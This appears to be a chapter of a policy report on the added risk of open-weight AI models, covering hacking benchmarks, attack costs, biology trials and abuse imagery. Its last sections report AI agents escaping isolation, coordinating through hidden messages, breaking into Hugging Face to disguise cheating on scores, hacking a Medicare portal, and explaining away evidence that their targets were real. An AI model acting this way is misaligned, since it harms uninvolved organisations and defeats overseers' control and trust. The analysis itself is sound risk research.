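When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it published its own hacking scores. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. So GLM-5.3 was level with the frontier at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them.

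Z.ai also compared how many attack-development tasks the two models completed over time. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had completed 105 and Mythos 5 had completed 181, or 72% more. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247, or 90% more, so a two-hour test would have made the gap look smaller.

Nobody had independently verified these scores when Z.ai published them, but later tests made the ExploitBench result more believable. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that when Anthropic then compared the two models itself, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but no obvious reason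 to exaggerate a competitor's abilities. On this test, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

Broader comparisons differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimates a lag of around four months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, using an index of hacking tests. Part of the difference may come from the jump in April, since scoring slightly below the February models rather than slightly above them adds about two months to the lag. Irregular's results suggest that long attacks remain harder for open models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar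 but not identical test.

In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to approved partners. Across two simulated break-ins, DeepSeek's model achieved an average of 73% of the goals and OpenAI's 81%, according to The Geek. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in the harder break-in, where the model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. If the overall figures are simple averages, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier break-in, with about 78% to 75%. Calculating DeepSeek's lag in months would also require knowing when a closed model first reached 73%.

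An open model even came first in another November test, run by the Israeli security company A Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each test environment contained 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw per environment. A Security built new applications for the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers, but the test included no Anthropic models. The result shows that open models are good enough at finding flaws in ordinary web applications, where the extra ability of the best closed models may not help much.

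### What an attack costs

Most of these tests give every model the same number of tokens or attempts. But attackers are limited by money, and open models usually cost less to run.

| What the money buys | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| One run on The Last Ones (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro $1.19; GLM-5.2 $46 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 |
| A short task both models always solve (AISI) | GLM-5.2 $6.12 | Opus 4.6 $15.17 |
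| The same, for another pair (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 | Opus 4.5 $12.50 |
| One attempt at a break-in (Vals, in Mediafax) | DeepSeek $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol $17–46 |
| One confirmed flaw (A Security, in Infosecurity Magazine) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.81; GLM-5.3 $10.49 | $9.54–31.85 |

One Opus run on The Last Ones costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. V4 Pro usually stopped early, so 70 runs might achieve little more than a single run.

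The savings also depend on which closed model is used for comparison. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the difference in the table comes from comparing cheap open models with a closed developer's most expensive ones.

### The two-week delay

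Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own service in August but held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

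Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had not set out to double the model's ability to exploit them, but the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so a well-funded outsider could have tried the same training. CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 would not have predicted the result.

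While Z.ai was still holding back the main model, it released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic later gave the smaller version public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

### Whether distillation explains the short lag

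Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag by letting a developer copy some of the results of expensive research without seeing the other model's weights. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way.

The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

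Copying Claude might explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building attacks, since Anthropic blocks such requests, but it is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's results. GLM-5.3 made its biggest gains in an area where Anthropic blocks requests, and Z.ai says the model improved by practising on tasks that other software graded automatically. Z.ai has an obvious reason to play down copying, and it may have used distillation for other abilities. But copying Claude's public answers probably does not explain the jump on ExploitBench.

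How long the lag lasts depends partly on how open developers make progress. If they rely on copying closed models, a company slows them down by keeping its best model private or by catching the false accounts used for copying. These measures will gain little time if open developers can make the same progress through their own practice tasks.

### What a few months are worth

A lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something equally good. Suppose a new closed model could exploit 1,000 flaws in the world's software, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After n months, 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ flaws would be left.

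| Months until an open model catches up | Flaws still open |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 89% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |

Attackers would find about 410 unfixed flaws after a lag of four months, almost four times the roughly 107 they would find after ten. A delay like Z.ai's would remove about a tenth. The 20% monthly fix rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If defenders fixed only 10% a month, 66% of the flaws would remain after four months and 35% after ten.

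Real patching is also less regular. Companies fix the easy flaws first, and some old equipment never gets an update. A published patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time before open models catch up. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American firms that got Mythos Preview in April. The firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and because disclosing a flaw does not ensure that everyone installs the repair.

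The lag suggests that new dangers will usually appear first in closed models. A regulator who watched only open models would learn of a new hacking ability months after a closed laboratory had it. The real delay could be longer than the published lag, because testers count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have used it internally for some time before that.

The other conclusion is that restrictions on closed models protect people only while the lag lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models only to approved users, which does little to stop a criminal once an equally good open model exists. In its report on the Vals test, The Geek suggests that such limits may be less effective than their developers expected. Both conclusions can be right. A regulator could test closed models first and treat the results as a warning of what anyone may be able to download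 a few months later.

The value of that warning depends on how quickly people can act on it. Four months is enough to fix a browser and get the update to most of its users. Amodei expects a defence in biology to take years, so even ten months would be too short. AISI warns against applying its results beyond hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

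## What open release adds to existing risk

GLM-5.3 can turn software flaws into working attacks, but so can several closed models, and criminals were breaking into computers long before any of them existed. Publishing a model's weights causes only the harm that would not have happened otherwise. The marginal risk of a release is the expected amount of this extra harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

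Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If a release raises the yearly chance of a €10 million loss from 1% to 3%, its marginal risk is €200,000 a year. Premise 5 of the argument, that open release adds more risk than benefit, is a claim about marginal risk in this sense, so a frightening test result isn't enough to settle it.

### Six steps for estimating the difference

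The risk added by an open release is the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating that difference, based on how security specialists analyse threats to computers. The table applies the steps to an invented case.

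| Step | What the analyst works out | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Criminals try to break into small firms' networks 1,000 times a year |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | 10 attempts succeed with existing tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents harm | Filters, updates and passwords stop the other 990 |
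| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What changes once an open model is available | 15 attempts succeed |
| 5. Ease of defence | How far defenders can respond | 12 succeed once defenders use the model too |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | Criminals still make only 1,000 attempts |

The marginal risk is 12 − 10 = 2 successful attacks a year. An analyst who stopped after the fourth step would have put it at 5, and one who left out existing risk might have attributed all 15 attacks to the model.

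The assumption in the last row matters most. If the model makes attacks so cheap that criminals try 5,000 times, and 1.2% still succeed, 60 attacks will succeed and the margin will be 50. Tests of a model usually measure how often an attack works, and provide little information about how many people will try one.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. One study, for example, reported that open language models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models made it worse.

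The added risk also depends on what open release is compared with. Suppose the developer could offer the same model as a closed service, and 11 attacks would then succeed. Publishing the weights adds 2 attacks compared with no release, but only 1 compared with the service. A regulator deciding whether to treat open models differently needs the second figure, which could be negative. If criminals easily got past the service's safeguards, and small firms could not afford the service for their own defence, 13 attacks might succeed with the closed release and 12 with the open one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, because the safeguards on closed models also fail. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any baseline.

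### When the baseline rises with every release

Suppose five developers publish open models one after another, and each release adds 2 successful attacks a year. If there were 10 attacks a year before the first release, there would be 20 after the fifth. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 2, but together the five releases would have doubled the yearly total. A regulator that approved any release that added 2 or fewer attacks a year would approve all five, as well as any later release that added 2 more.

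Developers do justify releases by arguing that they add little to the risk from models already available. OpenAI did so when it released gpt-oss, and the next developer can now point to that model. The problem is worse when two developers plan to publish equally good models in the same week. Each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other's will do the damage anyway. If both publish, 2 extra attacks happen that neither company counted.

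Defenders of the measure can reply that a developer decides about one release at a time. Withholding the fifth model doesn't delete the first four from people's computers, so the developer should weigh the 2 attacks this prevents against the fifth model's benefits. The baseline can also fall if firms improve their defences, and if they bring the total back to 10 before each release, it never goes above 12. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so a regulator could compare today's risk with the risk on a fixed date.

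The reply is convincing for a single developer but less so for a regulator, whose rule applies to all five. A regulator deciding whether to allow a whole class of releases should count all 10 attacks, because the rule could have prevented them.

A comparison made on the day of release can also become outdated through later fine-tuning and new jailbreaks. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers specify in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation, though the result would come too late to change the decision to release the model.

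### Cybersecurity: the disclosures of "Black October"

Between October 16 and 23, 2026, five major security problems became public, and security specialists began to call the month "Black October". One was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites reportedly use. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a server. Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work.

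Two groups found the PHP flaws with AI. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, under a programme that helps defenders repair software, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. Someone leaked the details before a fix was ready. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions, according to its chief executive. Volunteers had to do much of the repair work, and their first fix left out older versions of PHP.

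Far fewer attacks succeeded than one might infer from those figures. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, lists one confirmed campaign, in which intruders took over 24 firewalls in four countries. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the intruders' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Wiz had seen no complete successes in its own data. An attacker has to adapt the PHP attack to each target. In a test by Hacktron, frontier models did this within hours, while the open models it tried failed.

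The best-documented case of Black October gives little reason to blame open weights. At least one group that found the flaws used a closed model, and the open models in Hacktron's test were not good enough to exploit them. The other four problems are even less informative. One was a set of weak cryptographic keys at the company eMudhra, and no one has confirmed any misuse.

Attacks are hard to attribute to a particular model, open or closed, because a break-in leaves traces of the attacker's code but usually not the name of the model that wrote it. If the attacker used ChatGPT, OpenAI can search its records for matching requests, but nobody keeps such records for a private copy of an open model. Open models would therefore leave less evidence even if they were doing more harm, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that they are harmless. In Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*,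 a critic of the industry writes that apparent amateurs have recently used AI to hack more than 100 companies, for as little as $50 each. He doesn't say there whether the models were open.

One dark-web service certainly used an open model, but the model added almost nothing to existing risk. The service sold access to an "unrestricted" hacking AI. Analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined its leaked code, as reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. The AI was an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act as if it had no restrictions, and it mostly summarised public articles about security. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

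### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

The clearest evidence that open weights can add to the risk of hacking comes from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiment examined the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so attackers can read each fix before users receive it.

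The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. In one attempt, the model noticed a fix for a memory fault and found a way to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections stopped it, so it diagnosed the crashes, dropped the approaches that failed and added more stages to the attack. With the finished attack, a person only had to open a web page for the attacker to copy a file from their computer.

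GLM-5.3 broke all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which excludes most of the more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on early tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the target. A criminal would have to pay for some of this preparation too, but only once. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

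The six successes are also less independent than they look, because the model needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so similar attacks should now be harder.

This is good evidence for the fourth of the six steps. Ament and colleagues say that exploiting the patch gap used to take either considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model, and that an open model can now do the work. But they did not give the same task to a closed model that anyone can rent, so the experiment can't show how much of the danger comes from the weights being public. The attackers in this experiment also did not need a private copy of the model. They used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, and none of those companies, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. The researchers had described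 the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it the same way.

The study also leaves the fifth step unresolved, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Mozilla can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and shipping by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, or by shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week.

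### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought people were exaggerating when they said that Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, would be disastrous in the wrong hands. A few weeks before Black October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's hacking ability, and that little seemed to have changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. If Mythos itself had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but that these would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of danger.

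After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it and that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted a period of instability. He still thinks people are good at muddling through. He also notes that the Firefox attack works only if the attacker can get someone to visit the page, and that finding a flaw is just one of several steps to doing harm.

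Lambert was right to ask for evidence of actual damage, and a prediction of disaster should count for less if the disaster doesn't come. But in his comparison, defenders had a head start. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Mythos was announced, and in the meantime defenders had used Mythos itself to find and repair flaws. A quiet September doesn't show what would have happened without that head start, for example if the weights had leaked in April. One month is also a short wait, since a careful intruder may stay hidden for longer.

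In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models finding software flaws to be low. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. The first assumption has held up fairly well, because OpenAI and Anthropic give their strongest hacking models to defenders first. The second looks weaker after the PHP episode, in which a few volunteers had to repair software that most of the web depends on. Governments do not seem to expect defenders' head start to last. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users any more.

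### Biology: the trial by Hong and colleagues

There are no known attacks with AI-designed pathogens, so researchers have to measure whether models help people do the work such an attack would require. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. But information may not be the main obstacle, because laboratory work takes practical skill, which can't be measured with a questionnaire.

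In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference of one person that could easily be chance.

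On individual tasks, the group that had the models did better at four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped modestly, helped a lot or been a slight hindrance.

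So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the whole sequence. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting that models doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Participants may also have become better at using the models. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might use a model quite differently.

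Small effects matter because the possible harm is large. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as it multiplied success in the trial. That is a big assumption, but the calculation shows how large the uncertainty is. A factor of 1.4 would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. The top of the range would add 16,200, and the bottom would prevent 2,600.

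Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones, so even a precise answer would not tell a regulator what open weights add. That depends on how well the safeguards on closed services work. Open models would account for all of the risk that language models add if those safeguards stopped every would-be attacker, but publishing an equally capable model would add almost nothing if they stopped nobody. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons, so those companies evidently thought the safeguards would make some difference. For now, nobody can attribute any biological harm to open weights, and the case for worrying about them rests on what the next models may be able to do.

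### Synthetic images of child sexual abuse

People are already using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and open weights clearly contribute to this harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. Casper and colleagues, relying partly on the foundation's 2024 evidence, state that altered open models are the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

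The link to openness is easier to establish here than in hacking, because offenders depend on things they can do only with public weights. They fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular child, remove its filters and run it on their own computers, where no company sees the requests.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to a related harm, sexual images of people made without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop long before generative models existed, and by 2020 one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk. Once somebody has shared a model fine-tuned on a particular person, others need no skill to use it, and many image models run on a laptop or even a phone. Defence is also difficult because people can share the images through encrypted or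 anonymous channels. Kapoor and colleagues add that the volume of generated child abuse images could overwhelm the police, who may then take longer to find real children in danger.

How much open release adds to the risk is still unknown. The foundation's count covers one forum, and it can't show how many of the images offenders would have made with other tools. Bengio and colleagues say there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such abuse is. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that many harms come more from how available and capable a model is than from its openness, because people also misuse popular closed models on a large scale.

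The next open release won't necessarily make this harm much worse. The image models that offenders use are already on their computers, and withholding a new model would not remove them. A new programming model that can't produce pictures would add nothing to the harm, but an open video model with much greater realism could add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues think that preventing the spread of the general models is no longer feasible, but that websites and the police can still act against versions made specifically for abuse.

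### Benefits and their baseline

Judging whether premise 5 is true requires comparing the benefits of a release, like its risks, with what people could get without it. A firm that could rent an equally good closed model benefits from open weights only to the extent that they are cheaper, more private or easier to adapt. A researcher who needs to see inside the model may have no closed alternative.

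Independent research is probably the benefit of open release that is hardest to get another way. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. With the weights, researchers can study how a model produces an answer and repeat an experiment years later. Companies regularly retire closed models, and outsiders can then no longer check the results of earlier studies. Closed models' safeguards can also block research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive comments, which most closed models would have refused to write.

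But some research, such as tracing where a model's bias came from, requires the training data as well as the weights. In a September 2026 report, the software nonprofit Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

Privacy and low cost are also benefits, but users often have to choose between them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. That comparison assumes that a company hosts the model, which then receives the customer's data. A hospital that can't send patient records to anyone has to run the model itself. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the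 top model on the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips. These figures on hardware limits are more believable because they count against open models, which Mozilla campaigns for in a report its chief technology officer has described as partly advocacy.

A smaller private model may still be good enough. If the hospital wants to sort letters by department, it gives up little by using a model 23 points below the best, and patient records stay in the building.

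Open models also put pressure on the companies that sell closed ones, because a startup can build on a free model instead of paying to train its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and frontier models cost far more. The leading companies seem to take this competition seriously. Lawfare repeats a claim from an anonymous source, whom Axios describes as close to the Trump administration. The source says that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the companies have an obvious commercial motive.

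The effect on competition is limited. Free models do not loosen a few companies' hold on chips and data centres, and may increase demand for both. Smith and colleagues add that a dominant firm can publish selected models to make its own technology the standard, then profit from what volunteers build on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers may invest less in expensive new models if their customers can use free ones.

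Defence against hackers is the benefit people most often count twice. In the example of the 1,000 attacks, defenders' use of the open model reduced the number of successful attacks from 15 to 12. The margin of 2 already includes that reduction, so listing better defence as a separate benefit counts those three attacks twice.

Commentators disagree about how much defenders gain. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that another commentator, Papadatos, considers this overstated. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models for hacking ability, says AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to repair flaws in bulk and watch their networks. He also expects governments to further train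 open models such as GLM and Kimi into weapons worth billions of dollars. Defenders also get some of these advantages from closed models, so only part of the gain comes from open weights.

Kapoor and colleagues' six steps do not include a way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk. For the small firms in the example, both can be measured in money. Suppose a successful attack costs a firm €100,000, and the free model saves the firms €1 million a year in total. Two extra attacks a year would cost €200,000, so the release would be worth it, but 50 would cost €5 million, far more than the savings. The decision then depends on how many criminals will try, which tests of a model do not reveal. Money is a much poorer measure for abuse images, because the children in them get none of the savings.

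## The case that closed models are the larger risk

A developer that never publishes a model's weights still creates risk by training the model, testing it and selling access to it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never meant to release. People who consider closed models the larger risk cite incidents like this one. They also argue that new dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, that spies misuse closed services and could steal the models' weights, and that a few firms are gaining too much power.

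### Models that outsiders never see

Open models trail closed ones by several months, so closed models usually acquire a new dangerous ability first. Outsiders may not hear of it, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in August that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5. The company has no plans to sell it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so a regulator who tested only products on sale would never see it.

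Anthropic disclosed the model in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The August report covered the period up to July 15. If the next report comes six months later and has a similar cut-off, a model the company began using on July 16 could go unmentioned for seven months. By then an open model might have caught up with it.

Developers also tend to use models internally with fewer safeguards. Testers often switch off filters to find out what a model can do without them. Safeguards can be missing outside tests too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, 133 million in all, between May 2025 and April 2026. That is a lot of unfiltered use, though it doesn't mean any contractor asked for such help, and a company knows its contractors better than its customers.

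Companies that publish their weights, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, also use their models internally before release, and an accident at that stage would look much the same as one at a closed developer. The argument therefore applies to whichever developers have the most capable models, so it singles out closed developers only while they stay ahead.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store.

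In July OpenAI gave agents a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that its models had never solved. Some agents kept trying when they got stuck and began looking for help on other companies' systems. Of the problems they discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

The break-in at Hugging Face was at its worst between July 11 and 13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

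Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers by cheating, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could disguise the cheating. OpenAI's scoring program did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

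Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it distributes. Tampering could have made the harm much greater, because people all over the world download open-weight models from its site.

### Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these runs. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

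Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

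In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour. It later took back much of that in a longer assessment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs of a real target, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but the change shows that a developer's first account of its own accident can be unreliable.

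Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on June 19. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent was researching medical spending and tried to get non-public data from a different agency. After that failed, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

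The damage was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or shut down an essential service. They are serious because capable models attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. All the models were closed, but that did not cause the attacks, and an equally capable open-weight model might have done the same if tested as carelessly. The incidents are also better evidence about internal testing than about the services customers buy. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

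### What a developer can do after an accident

Defenders of closed models reply that the developers were able to end these incidents. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it isolated the weights of the research model, delayed further training and tightened its agents' internet access. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

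A developer can also improve the next model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the test was a simulation.

The biggest advantage of closed models may be the records their developers keep. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as those it already knew about. By October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, so they could study why so many of the agents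 had joined the attack.

Nobody can collect transcripts from every copy of an open-weight model. If a private copy of GLM-5.3 broke into 41 servers, the person who started the attack might be the only one with a transcript.

This is a strong reply, but a developer can stop only what it has noticed, and it may choose not to warn victims.

### How late the discoveries came

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer identified it | Delay | Who noticed first |
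|---|---|---|---|---|
| By an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic |
| Earliest of the three Anthropic disclosed in July | April | July 24 | About 3 months | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days | Hugging Face |

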